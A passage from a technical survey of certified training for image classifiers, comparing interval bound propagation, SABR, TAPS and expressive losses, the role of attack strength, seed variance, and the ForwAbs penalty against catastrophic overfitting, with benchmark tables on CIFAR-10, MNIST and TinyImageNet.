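The weight on both penalties falls to zero as the radius reaches its target. With this method, Shi and colleagues raised the radius over 80 epochs and trained for 160 in total. The table shows their results for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs.

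| Components | Clean accuracy (%) | IBP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no batch normalisation | 42.92 | 30.57 |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| Batch normalisation and new initialisation | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| Batch normalisation and both penalties | 47.55 | 33.66 |
| All of these | 48.28 | 34.42 |

Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the gain. The new initialisation does not help on its own, partly because batch normalisation rescales every layer and so weakens the effect of the initial weights, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. It adds 0.8 points of IBP accuracy when the penalties are also present. The best earlier method with this type of network had reached 33.38% after 2,000 epochs.

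### Why loose bounds have trained better than tight ones

A tighter bound should give a better estimate of the worst-case loss, and much tighter bounds than IBP exist. Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and tracks how the ReLU's output depends on the input. In the example above, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) lies below (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, which leaves an upper limit of 1, the exact maximum.

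Yet training on such bounds has usually given worse networks. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that IBP beats DeepPoly, a linear relaxation method, in both clean and certified accuracy. Comparisons with CROWN-IBP are less clear, because it uses linear relaxation only while the radius grows and then switches to IBP. CROWN-IBP reached 30.33% IBP accuracy on the 160-epoch schedule of Shi and colleagues, with batch normalisation throughout, against 32.99% for plain IBP. But the fast version of CROWN-IBP they tested tends to need longer training, and in older results with 3,200 epochs, CROWN-IBP led by 33.06% to 31.56%.

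According to *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), tightness is only one of three properties that matter for training. The others are continuity, meaning that the loss does not jump when the weights change slightly, and sensitivity, which concerns how strongly the bounds react to such changes. DeepPoly is tight but not continuous. For the lower line of a ReLU, it uses either y = 0 or y = x, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. It chooses y = 0 when the input range is [−1.01, 1] and y = x when the range is [−1, 1.01], so a tiny change to the weights can move the lower limit of that ReLU from 0 to −1. IBP's limits change continuously with the weights.

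*On the Paradox of Certified Training* found that improving one property of the tight relaxations, as this explanation suggests doing, often damages another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* smooths the loss instead of changing the relaxation, so that gradient descent can work with tight bounds. The leading methods keep IBP because it is easy to train with, and reduce its influence by giving up the guarantee that the training loss is an upper bound.

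Some losses combine interval bounds with an attack because pure IBP training restricts the network heavily. As the formula |W₂||W₁|r shows, the weights can respond by shrinking, or by changing sign so that all routes from an input to an output push in the same direction. In the second case nothing cancels, and IBP is exact for a linear network. Both changes tighten the bound, but they also limit the functions the network can compute. Neurons can also switch off. Müller and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. After PGD training, 36.5% of ReLUs were on for a typical image, and IBP's bounds allowed 65.5% to change state somewhere in the box. After IBP training, only 26.2% were on and 1.2% could change state. Such a network is very easy to verify, but it uses fewer of its neurons.

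### SABR: a small box around the attack

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small part of the box and uses an attack to decide which part. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run an attack to find a point in the box with a high loss.
2. Set the half-width of a smaller box to λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Centre the smaller box on the attacked point, but move it inwards wherever it would stick out of the original box.
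4. Compute the IBP loss over the smaller box and train on it.

Suppose ε is 8/255, λ is 0.25 and the attack raises a pixel by the full 8/255. The smaller box has a half-width of 2/255, so its centre moves back to +6/255, and it covers changes from +4/255 to +8/255, with the attacked point at its edge. SABR becomes ordinary adversarial training when λ = 0 and ordinary IBP training when λ = 1.

In thousands of dimensions, SABR's smaller box fills only a tiny fraction of the original one, so its IBP loss may be lower than the worst-case loss. Müller and colleagues rely on the attack to place the box near the worst point. The smaller box gives far tighter bounds, because their width grows faster than the box's radius. Lowering the bound also conflicts less with accuracy. When they compared the gradient of each training loss with that of the ordinary loss, the average cosine similarity was 0.56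 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05.

As λ falls from 1, clean accuracy rises and the accuracy that IBP can certify falls quickly. The accuracy that branch and bound can certify rises at first, then drops once the network becomes too hard to verify. SABR therefore needs a strong verifier after training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 52.85% for IBP training. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was only 0.16 points higher than IBP training's, though its clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher.

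### TAPS: an attack inside the network

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, a method that splits the network in two. IBP carries the original box through the first part and produces a box of possible values for the neurons at the split. PGD then searches that box for the values that maximize the loss after passing through the second part. The attack therefore changes hidden neurons rather than the image.

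The two parts make errors in opposite directions. The box at the cut contains combinations of values that no allowed image can produce, which makes the estimated loss too high. PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which makes the estimate too low. TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class. A single attack on a photograph of a cat might find a point where "cat" still scores slightly higher than the other classes, although "dog" scores highest at one nearby point and "frog" at another. Separate attacks find both of these points, and TAPS combines the results into one loss.

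Training the first part of the network requires a gradient that passes back through the attack to the ends of the box, and this gradient is not well defined. If only values exactly at an end passed a gradient back, most neurons would receive none, and a tiny shift of the attacked point could switch the gradient on or off. Mao and colleagues use a gradual rule. For a neuron whose interval runs from l to u, and for which the attack chose the value z, the share of the gradient that reaches the lower end is

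max(0, 1 − (z − l) / (0.5(u − l)))

The rule for the upper end is symmetric. On the interval [0, 1], an attacked value of 0.1 passes 80% of its gradient to the lower end and none to the upper end, while a value at the midpoint passes none to either.

The final training loss is the TAPS loss multiplied by the IBP loss, so each loss's gradient is multiplied by the value of the other. The IBP gradient therefore gets more weight on images with a high TAPS loss, and vice versa. In a test with a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was one sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was one fifth of SABR's. A variant, STAPS, combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

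### Expressive losses

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, all from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, are much simpler. They run an attack on the image and IBP on the full box separately, then combine the results with a coefficient α between 0 and 1. If A is the adversarial loss and B is the IBP loss, the formulas are:

- CC-IBP: the loss computed from (1 − α) · (score differences at the attacked point) + α · (IBP's limits on those differences)
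- MTL-IBP: (1 − α)A + αB
- Exp-IBP: A^(1−α) · B^α

In the earlier invented example of a cat photograph, the dog-minus-cat score was −1.0 at the attacked point and the verifier's limit on it was +2.0, which gave losses of 0.31 and 2.13. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the scores to get +0.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. MTL-IBP averages the losses to get 1.22. Exp-IBP takes the square root of the product of the losses, which is 0.82. MTL-IBP's value is always at least as high as the other two, so it needs a smaller α to put the same weight on the bound.

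De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it meets these conditions:

- For every α from 0 to 1, the loss lies between the adversarial loss and the verified loss.
- The loss changes continuously with α and increases as α increases.
- It equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the verified loss at α = 1.

All three formulas satisfy the definition, and so does SABR with λ as the coefficient. TAPS has no comparable coefficient because its cut can only move by whole layers. De Palma and colleagues argue that being able to choose any point between the two losses matters more than the exact formula, because the best balance depends on the radius and the verifier. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, they chose α = 0.004 at 2/255, where branch and bound is effective, and α = 0.5 at 8/255, where it is less so.

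The following results for CIFAR-10 support them. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (Shi and colleagues) | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 |
| SABR (Müller and colleagues) | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| STAPS (Mao and colleagues) | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 |
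| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61 / 61.65 | 53.97 / 35.04 |

All the combined methods have much better clean accuracy than IBP, and the differences among them are small. CC-IBP's initial lead over SABR on TinyImageNet, 26.39% certified accuracy against 21.36%, came mostly from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it performed about as well as their own losses.

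These comparisons are not very precise. De Palma and colleagues chose the coefficients using the test images, which they describe as standard practice in the field, and the rows come from different papers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) objects to comparing methods by one tuned network each, because a method can look worse just because its developers aimed for a different balance of clean and certified accuracy. It proposes giving each method the same tuning budget and comparing the methods' Pareto fronts. A network is on its method's Pareto front if no other network from that method does better on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other.

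Müller et al. and Mao et al. had designed their methods to estimate the worst-case loss more accurately. De Palma et al. tested whether more accurate estimates give better networks. They trained networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using several coefficients for each. On 100 held-out images, they then compared each training loss with a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per score difference. The coefficient that best balanced ordinary and robust loss often did not give the most accurate estimate. At 2/255, the better networks came from training losses above the branch-and-bound value, and at 8/255 from losses below it. The result at 2/255 is stronger evidence because the branch-and-bound value is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it must be an overestimate. A training loss below it, as at 8/255,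 may still be close to the true worst-case loss.

### A weighted sum and a weighted product

MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP behave alike when the IBP loss is moderate, but very differently when it is huge. Suppose the adversarial loss is 2 and the IBP loss is 1,000,000, about what De Palma, Durand and colleagues measured for an untrained CNN-7. The table shows the value of each combined loss and how far it would drop if the IBP loss halved. The last two columns repeat this for an IBP loss of 10.

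| Loss | Value at 1,000,000 | Drop if halved | Value at 10 | Drop if halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.02 | 20,002 | 10,000 | 2.16 | 0.1 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 10⁻⁸ | 2.01 | 0.005 | 2.00000008 | 0.00000005 |
| Exp-IBP, α = 0.02 | 2.60 | 0.036 | 2.07 | 0.028 |

With α = 0.02, the IBP term in MTL-IBP far outweighs the attack loss at the start of training. With α = 10⁻⁸, the term is manageable at the start, but it does almost nothing to tighten the bound once the IBP loss has fallen to 10. No fixed α works well both early and late in training. Exp-IBP responds to the percentage change in the IBP loss, so halving that loss has a similar effect whether it is large or small.

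The gradients differ in the same way. Each layer multiplies the width of the bounds, so shrinking all the weights of a ten-layer network by 1% lowers a very large IBP loss by roughly 10%. The gradient of the IBP loss is therefore about proportional to the loss itself. MTL-IBP multiplies this gradient by α, and the weight updates can still become enormous. Exp-IBP divides the gradient by the IBP loss and multiplies it by the Exp-IBP loss, which is much smaller.

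The problem is far worse on an untrained PreActResNet18, where the IBP loss is 2×10¹⁶. The MTL-IBP loss would start at 2×10⁸ even with α = 10⁻⁸, while the Exp-IBP loss with α = 0.02 would start at about 4.2. De Palma, Durand and colleagues used these values of α for this network on CIFAR-10, and made MTL-IBP workable by raising both α and the radius for the bounds from zero over the first 25 epochs.

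They also tested how far each loss could lower the bound by training PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tuning every method to minimize the IBP loss on validation images. Exp-IBP reached almost 20% IBP accuracy, and its IBP loss on the training images fell from more than 10¹⁷ to 2.67 between the first and second epochs. MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR ended with IBP losses of 9.89, 24.06 and 69.09 and had almost no IBP accuracy. Without the gradual increase, their losses stayed above 44. Larger coefficients led to numerical errors or to networks that gave every image the same class, and pure IBP training also failed. The short schedule contributed to these failures because it lacked gradient clipping, which is commonly used to limit the size of each update.

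Exp-IBP puts much less weight on reducing the IBP loss when the attack misses the points where the loss is high. If the attack finds a loss of only 0.001, the Exp-IBP loss with α = 0.02 is about 0.0015 even when the IBP loss is 1,000,000. In MTL-IBP, the weight on the IBP loss does not depend on the attack. Exp-IBP can also be harder to tune. On CNN-7 at 2/255, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues found good results only in a narrow range around α = 0.1. MTL-IBP also works well in that setting, because the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues already keep the bounds small, so there is less reason to prefer Exp-IBP.

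## How strong the attack must be when the goal is certified accuracy

MTL-IBP, SABR and the other combined methods run an attack on every image at every training step. Their interval bounds also cover points that the attack misses, so a fast attack might do as well as a slower, stronger one. Most published training recipes rely on this, although the most direct test of it covers only two losses on CIFAR-10.

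### The usual settings

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues use a one-step attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet. The attack starts at a random point in the box, takes a step of 10ε and clips the result, so it always returns a corner of the box. Such an attack is a poor choice for training when used alone. When Wong and colleagues trained with a step of 2ε, which also reaches the corners, their network had no robustness to PGD.

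The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where De Palma and colleagues follow earlier work and use PGD-8 with steps of 0.25ε. They also run the attack over a radius of 4.2/255, while still computing the IBP bounds at 2/255, to give the attack more influence on the loss. SABR had achieved something similar by multiplying the bounds by 0.8 before each ReLU. More steps or a larger radius can therefore strengthen an attack, and studies often change both at once.

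In CTBench, Mao and colleagues give SABR, TAPS and STAPS ten attack steps on MNIST at 0.1 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, eight on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, five on MNIST at 0.3 and one on TinyImageNet. They give MTL-IBP one step except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they use eight steps and double the attack radius. They report that MTL-IBP works best with one step and that more steps lower its certified accuracy, but they publish no figures for this comparison.

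It is also unclear how weak CTBench's one-step attack is. CTBench states that it uses three restarts everywhere. Taken literally, this means that the one-step attack tries three random starting points, computes one gradient at each, and keeps the result with the highest loss. It would then need three times as many gradients as the attack De Palma and colleagues use, and should be somewhat stronger. The training times do not settle the question, because MTL-IBP took twice as long as IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while CTBench's formula for training time predicts 1.5 times as long with one start and 2.5 times with three.

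### One step against eight

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: with no attack, using the unaltered image in place of the attacked one; with a single-step attack that has a random start and a step size of at least 2ε; and with PGD-8. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Attack in training | CC-IBP, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2/255 | CC-IBP, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 8/255 |
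|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.12 / 38.80 | 81.22 / 36.09 | 57.95 / 33.21 | 55.62 / 33.62 |
| One step | 80.22 / 62.94 | 79.70 / 62.67 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 53.35 / 35.44 |
| PGD-8 | 80.09 / 63.78 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.12 / 35.17 | 53.30 / 35.19 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, training with PGD-8 instead of a one-step attack raises certified accuracy by 0.84 points for CC-IBP and 0.57 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the one-step attack gives higher certified accuracy, by 0.10 points for CC-IBP and 0.25 for MTL-IBP. Training with PGD-8 took about 65% longer than training with the one-step attack, which added 15 to 18% to the time needed without an attack. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack is preferable on most benchmarks.

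The comparison slightly favours the attack used to tune the hyperparameters. The one-step and PGD-8 rows both use the hyperparameters of the main experiments, which De Palma and colleagues had tuned with PGD-8 at 2/255 and with one step at 8/255. In both cases, the attack used for tuning did better. If α were tuned separately for each attack, the gaps might shrink or change sign.

The attack matters more at 2/255 than at 8/255 because the IBP bound contributes less to the training loss. MTL-IBP uses α = 0.004 at 2/255, which gives the adversarial loss 99.6% of the weight, compared with half at 8/255. After training at 2/255, IBP alone certified none of the test images, while branch and bound certified 63.24%. At 8/255, IBP certified 34.64% and branch and bound only 35.44%. At the smaller radius, then, the IBP term mainly keeps the network easy enough for branch and bound to verify, and robustness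 has to come mostly from training on the attack.

Measurements in CTBench support this. Mao and colleagues replaced each network with a local linear approximation and divided the width of the approximation's exact output bounds by the width of its IBP bounds. A ratio near 1 means that IBP is almost exact, which requires strong constraints on the weights. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose steadily as this ratio fell, and the best networks had ratios close to 0. At the larger radii, the ratios were much higher and their relation to certified accuracy was unclear.

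### How much the training seed matters

Many of these differences are below one point, and certified accuracy also varies with the random seed used in training. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos ignore differences of up to 0.5 points because that was the largest standard deviation they saw when training each method with three seeds. By that rule, the gains from PGD-8 at 2/255 are large enough to count, but the losses of certified accuracy at 8/255 are too small.

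But the rule is lenient. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Mao and colleagues also trained every method in CTBench with three seeds and found standard deviations in certified accuracy from 0.03 points, on MNIST, to 0.68, for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

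For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the measured standard deviation was 0.37, so two single runs typically differ by about 0.5 points. The 0.57-point gain from PGD-8 is barely larger than that. The 0.84-point gain for CC-IBP is more convincing, and since both losses showed a gain, a small real benefit is likely. At 8/255, the measured standard deviation for MTL-IBP was 0.18, so chance could easily have produced the 0.25-point gap between two runs. That gap is the closest thing to published evidence that extra steps lower certified accuracy.

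Le and Cao (2026) give a much more pessimistic estimate in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one at 99.4% test accuracy. They ran a branch-and-bound verifier on 100 test images for up to five minutes per image. At a radius of 0.007, the networks' certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second dataset, images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with the largest gains in eleven papers, including 7.26 points for SABR, and judge such gains unconvincing.

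Le and Cao, however, trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy, using neither an attack nor a bound. They also chose radii at which certified accuracy falls steeply. The average was 81.6% at 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001 of radius, so seeds that shift a network's robustness by only 0.001 produce the whole spread. The spread in CTBench, which used certified training at the usual radii, was far smaller. SABR's average lead over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 8.3 points, twelve times the larger of the two standard deviations. Le and Cao's request for confidence intervals is still reasonable, especially for claims about attack steps, which depend on differences of less than a point.

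### The attack without the bound

Every comparison of one-step and eight-step attacks includes an IBP term. As a control, De Palma, Durand and colleagues trained networks on the one-step attack alone. The table compares the AutoAttack accuracy, in percent, of the resulting networks with that of published networks trained on expressive losses.

| Setting | Attack alone | Expressive loss |
|---|---|---|
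| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 | 94.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 36.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.46 | 69.33 |

In the first two settings, the attack alone is useless, as expected from catastrophic overfitting at large radii. The strength of the attack therefore cannot explain the robustness of the expressive-loss networks.

Networks trained with expressive losses may owe their accuracy under attack almost entirely to the bound. A complete experiment would also include a network trained with IBP and no attack under the same conditions. CTBench allows an approximate comparison. Its IBP networks kept 94.30% accuracy under attack on MNIST at 0.3 and 35.48% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the figures for expressive losses. The benefit of adding the attack is clearer in clean accuracy, where Mao and colleagues report 54.28% for MTL-IBP and 48.51% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

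At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the order is reversed. Training with the attack alone does not collapse, and the resulting network's AutoAttack accuracy is five points higher than that of the expressive-loss network. The bound is needed here only to make the network verifiable, not to prevent collapse.

### Do certified networks make attacks easier?

Mao and colleagues offer an explanation for why weak attacks work. They call a ReLU unstable if it is on for some images in the box and off for others. A network with no unstable ReLUs in a box is linear there, so the gradient of any one score difference has the same direction throughout the box. With two classes, a full step along the sign of the gradient then reaches the exact worst case. With ten classes it may not, because the gradient of the loss combines the directions that favour each wrong class, but further steps still have much less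 to correct.

Finding the exact share of unstable ReLUs is itself computationally hard, so Mao and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw 50 random perturbations. Each entry comes from a standard normal distribution, clipped to [−1, 1] and multiplied by ε.
2. Run the 50 perturbed images through the network and record which ReLUs are on.
3. Count a ReLU as unstable if it is on for at least one of these images and off for at least one other.

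Clipping puts about 32% of the entries at exactly +ε or −ε, so the samples include many values at the edge of the permitted range as well as values near the original image. The figure for MNIST at ε = 0.1, where IBP training left about a third as many unstable ReLUs as EDAC, comes from samples drawn this way.

Sampling can miss a ReLU that switches only in a small part of the box, so it gives a lower bound on the number that switch. IBP gives an upper bound because it counts every ReLU that could switch. The table shows both bounds for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, as percentages of all ReLUs.

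| Training method | Found by sampling | Possible according to IBP |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 |

Mao and colleagues describe the two limits as very close for certified networks. That is fair for IBP, but for MTL-IBP the upper limit is more than twice the lower one. MTL-IBP also has the most unstable ReLUs of the six methods by either measure, yet Mao and colleagues recommend the weakest attack for it. The factor of three comes from IBP training, which uses no attack.

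This evidence is a correlation between a type of training and a property of the finished network. Mao and colleagues did not vary the strength of the attack and measure how much of the worst-case loss each version missed. They measured the networks after training, but the attack has to work from the first epochs. Random perturbations may also fail to switch ReLUs that a deliberate attack would switch. Mao and colleagues say only that their result is consistent with the use of one-step attacks, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

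The explanation would also account for only half of CTBench's advice. If the loss is nearly linear, extra steps should change very little, which doesn't explain why they would lower certified accuracy. One possible cause is the fixed coefficient α. A stronger attack raises the adversarial loss and may increase its influence on the weights, which would make the IBP term relatively weaker and the network harder to certify. In that case, raising α would restore certified accuracy. Testing this conjecture would require tuning α separately for each number of steps.

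Another result also casts doubt on whether the attack must come close to the worst case. When De Palma, Bunel and colleagues retrained SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they let its attack use a radius of 4.2/255. With λ = 0.01, the box that SABR bounds is so small that it can lie entirely outside the box on which they later tested the network. This version still reached 79.69% clean and 63.33% certified accuracy, slightly better than the 79.24% and 62.84% that Müller and colleagues had published. Finding the worst permitted point is unlikely to explain these results, because the training can bound points outside the permitted region. This is consistent with the earlier result that a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss often does not produce a better network.

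### What a joint search selected

Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned all the hyperparameters together, including the attack's. For each method and setting, an automated search trained 300 networks in three runs of 100, using earlier results to choose the next configuration. The attack could have one to ten steps and a radius up to three times the normal one. They always used a single random start, reasoning that each image gets a new start in every epoch anyway.

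They then estimated how much of the variation in performance each hyperparameter explained. For SABR, the size of the small box was highly important in every setting, and the number of attack steps and the attack radius were also important. This makes sense because SABR uses the attack to choose which part of the box to bound, and a bad choice leaves the rest uncovered. MTL-IBP bounds the whole box wherever the attack lands. Its most consistently influential hyperparameter was α, followed on many benchmarks by the training and attack radii.

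The next table compares the number of steps in CTBench with the number in the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list from their Pareto fronts. Each cell lists its configurations from lowest to highest certified accuracy.

| Setting | MTL-IBP, CTBench | MTL-IBP, joint search | SABR, CTBench | SABR, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 6, 4, 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 3, 3, 10 | 10 | 1, 1, 5 |
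| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1 | 7, 7 | 1 | 2, 5, 8 |

None of the listed MTL-IBP configurations uses a single-step attack. The only listed configurations with one step are for SABR at 8/255, where CTBench uses ten steps. The step sizes are also large, roughly one to two times the radius if the listed values are multiples of the radius, as their range suggests. An attack with such large steps jumps between distant parts of the box, while the PGD-8 attack of De Palma and colleagues moves a quarter of the radius at a time.

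These results don't show which step counts are optimal, because the other settings change with them. Between SABR's second and third configurations at 8/255, the number of steps rises from one to five, but the attack's radius factor falls from 2.74 to 1.35 and λ rises from 0.34 to 0.5. The search also trained each configuration only once and evaluated it on test images with verifiers that need little compute. Branch and bound was run later, and only on selected configurations. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rank correlation between the certified accuracies from the search and the final ones was 0.33 over ten configurations, so the accuracies used in the search were a poor guide to final certified accuracy.

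At 8/255, the MTL-IBP configuration with ten attack steps reached 35.74% certified accuracy, against 35.41% for CTBench's one-step version. The difference is within the 0.5-point threshold, so the extra steps gave no measurable gain, and the ten-step configuration's clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP with a seven-step attack reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, compared with 35.97% and 27.73% for CTBench's one-step version. Seed variation cannot plausibly explain a gain of almost three points in certified accuracy. But Kaulen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to larger radii and a smaller α, the weight on the bound (0.001, compared with 0.05 in CTBench). With so little weight on the bound, training on TinyImageNet resembles training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the attack matters most. The case for the one-step default is weakest on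 TinyImageNet, and the direct comparison by De Palma and colleagues did not include this dataset.

### Certified training with no attack at all

The joint search also covered IBP and CROWN-IBP, which use no attack. For each method, the table shows the configuration with the highest certified accuracy, again with clean accuracy first.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
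|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 8/255, all four methods certify about 35% of the test images, and IBP is within 0.4 points of MTL-IBP. Even this small gap overstates MTL-IBP's advantage, because it comes from choosing the best of many networks by their test results. The two methods are also close on MNIST at 0.3, with certified accuracies of 94.00% for IBP and 93.73% for MTL-IBP in the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues compare with earlier work.

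IBP became this competitive partly because the search put the loss on unaltered images back into the training objective. Early IBP training used a weighted sum of that loss and the IBP loss, but later work dropped it. In the configuration with 35.35% certified accuracy, the loss on unaltered images still has about 46% of the weight at the end of training. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues used the same kind of sum when they removed the attack from MTL-IBP, and the results agree fairly well. At 8/255, theirs had 55.62% clean and 33.62% certified accuracy, while one of the tuned IBP networks had 56.87% and 32.83%.

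The tuned results also show that removing the attack at 2/255 does less damage than an earlier comparison suggested. The best attack-free result, from CROWN-IBP, is less than four points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy and about three behind in clean accuracy. In the earlier comparison, removing the attack reduced MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from over 62% to 36.09%. De Palma and colleagues had raised α for that run, but only to 0.01, so little in the training loss encouraged robustness once the adversarial loss was gone. The tuned IBP network gave its IBP loss at least 74% of the weight throughout training and reached 55.99% certified accuracy.

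An attack is therefore most clearly useful at small radii. At 8/255, it mainly improves clean accuracy at a similar level of certified accuracy. SABR reached 54.93% clean and 34.96% certified accuracy, while the closest IBP configuration reached 52.59% and 35.09%. But among networks with higher clean accuracy and weaker guarantees, Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP and CROWN-IBP, which never run an attack during training, gave the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

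## Using interval bounds to stop catastrophic overfitting

Interval bounds can also help train networks that need to withstand attacks but don't need certificates. During catastrophic overfitting, a one-step attack misses high-loss points that an interval bound covers, so De Palma, Durand and colleagues tested whether adding such a bound to one-step training prevents the overfitting. It does on CIFAR-10, though it can reduce robustness at smaller radii. On CIFAR-100, other remedies work better.

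### More attack steps, smaller bounds

The idea came from experiments on networks trained without any bound. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with three different attacks and computed each network's average IBP loss.

| Radius | N-FGSM | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1,910,000 | 1,720,000 | 979,000 |
| 16/255 | 2,930,000 | 1,010,000 | 357,000 |
| 24/255 | 3,310,000 | 213,000 | 26,000 |

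At every radius, the IBP loss falls as the number of attack steps rises. With PGD, it also falls as the radius grows, even though the box gets bigger. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to multi-step attacks producing networks that are closer to linear inside the box, which makes the bounds smaller. If so, training that directly reduces the bounds might make the extra attack steps unnecessary.

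The table makes the link look stronger than it is. N-FGSM had almost no robustness left at 24/255 and varied widely between runs at 16/255, so those rows partly compare networks that collapsed with networks that did not. At 8/255, where none of the three networks collapsed, PGD-5 lowers the IBP loss by only a tenth. Linearity alone also doesn't make interval bounds tight, since IBP ignores cancellation even in a perfectly linear network. Mao and colleagues found that training without IBP hardly improves the ratio between the exact width of the outputs and the width that IBP computes. PGD probably lowers the IBP loss mainly by making the outputs vary less within the box.

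Conversely, a simple argument suggests that small bounds prevent collapse. If IBP shows that no score difference can vary by more than w inside the box, then the cross-entropy loss also varies by at most w, because it never changes by more than the largest change in the score differences. The hump in the earlier loss curve rose 1 above the loss at the original image, so any w below 1 would rule it out.

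But the bounds in these experiments are often far too loose for this argument to apply. In one CNN-7 experiment at 16/255, a penalty on bound width raised AutoAttack accuracy from 7.13% to 17.61%, but the IBP loss was still 77, which means the bounds allowed a wrong class to outscore the correct one by about 75. The penalty must therefore work indirectly, perhaps by limiting the weights that make the loss nonlinear. The small network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied fits this idea, because its collapse came from one filter whose weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters.

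### ForwAbs

The penalty in that experiment was ForwAbs, short for "forward pass in absolute value". De Palma and colleagues designed it as a cheaper substitute for the IBP loss. It follows the IBP rule for affine layers and leaves out the ReLUs:

1. Every pixel starts with an interval of width 2ε. After the first layer, the widths are w₁ = 2ε|W₁|1, where the final 1 stands for a list of ones. Each neuron's width is thus 2ε times the sum of its absolute weights.
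2. At each later layer k, multiply by the absolute weights again: wₖ = |Wₖ|wₖ₋₁.
3. Add up the widths of all the outputs.
4. Train on the adversarial loss plus λ times this total.

The resulting widths are never smaller than IBP's. A ReLU cannot move two numbers further apart, so it never widens an interval. Because |Wₖ| has no negative entries, wider intervals going into a layer cannot produce narrower ones coming out. Applying this layer by layer proves the result for the whole network. The two methods agree if every ReLU stays on throughout the box, or if the network has no ReLUs. The total width also limits the width of every score difference, which is at most the sum of the two scores' widths.

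For example, a network might have two input pixels with ε = 0.1, two hidden neurons with weights (2, −3) and (1, 1), and two outputs with weights (1, −2) and (−1, 1). The hidden widths are 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The output widths are 1.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 and 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, for a total of 3.2. With λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.032 to the loss.

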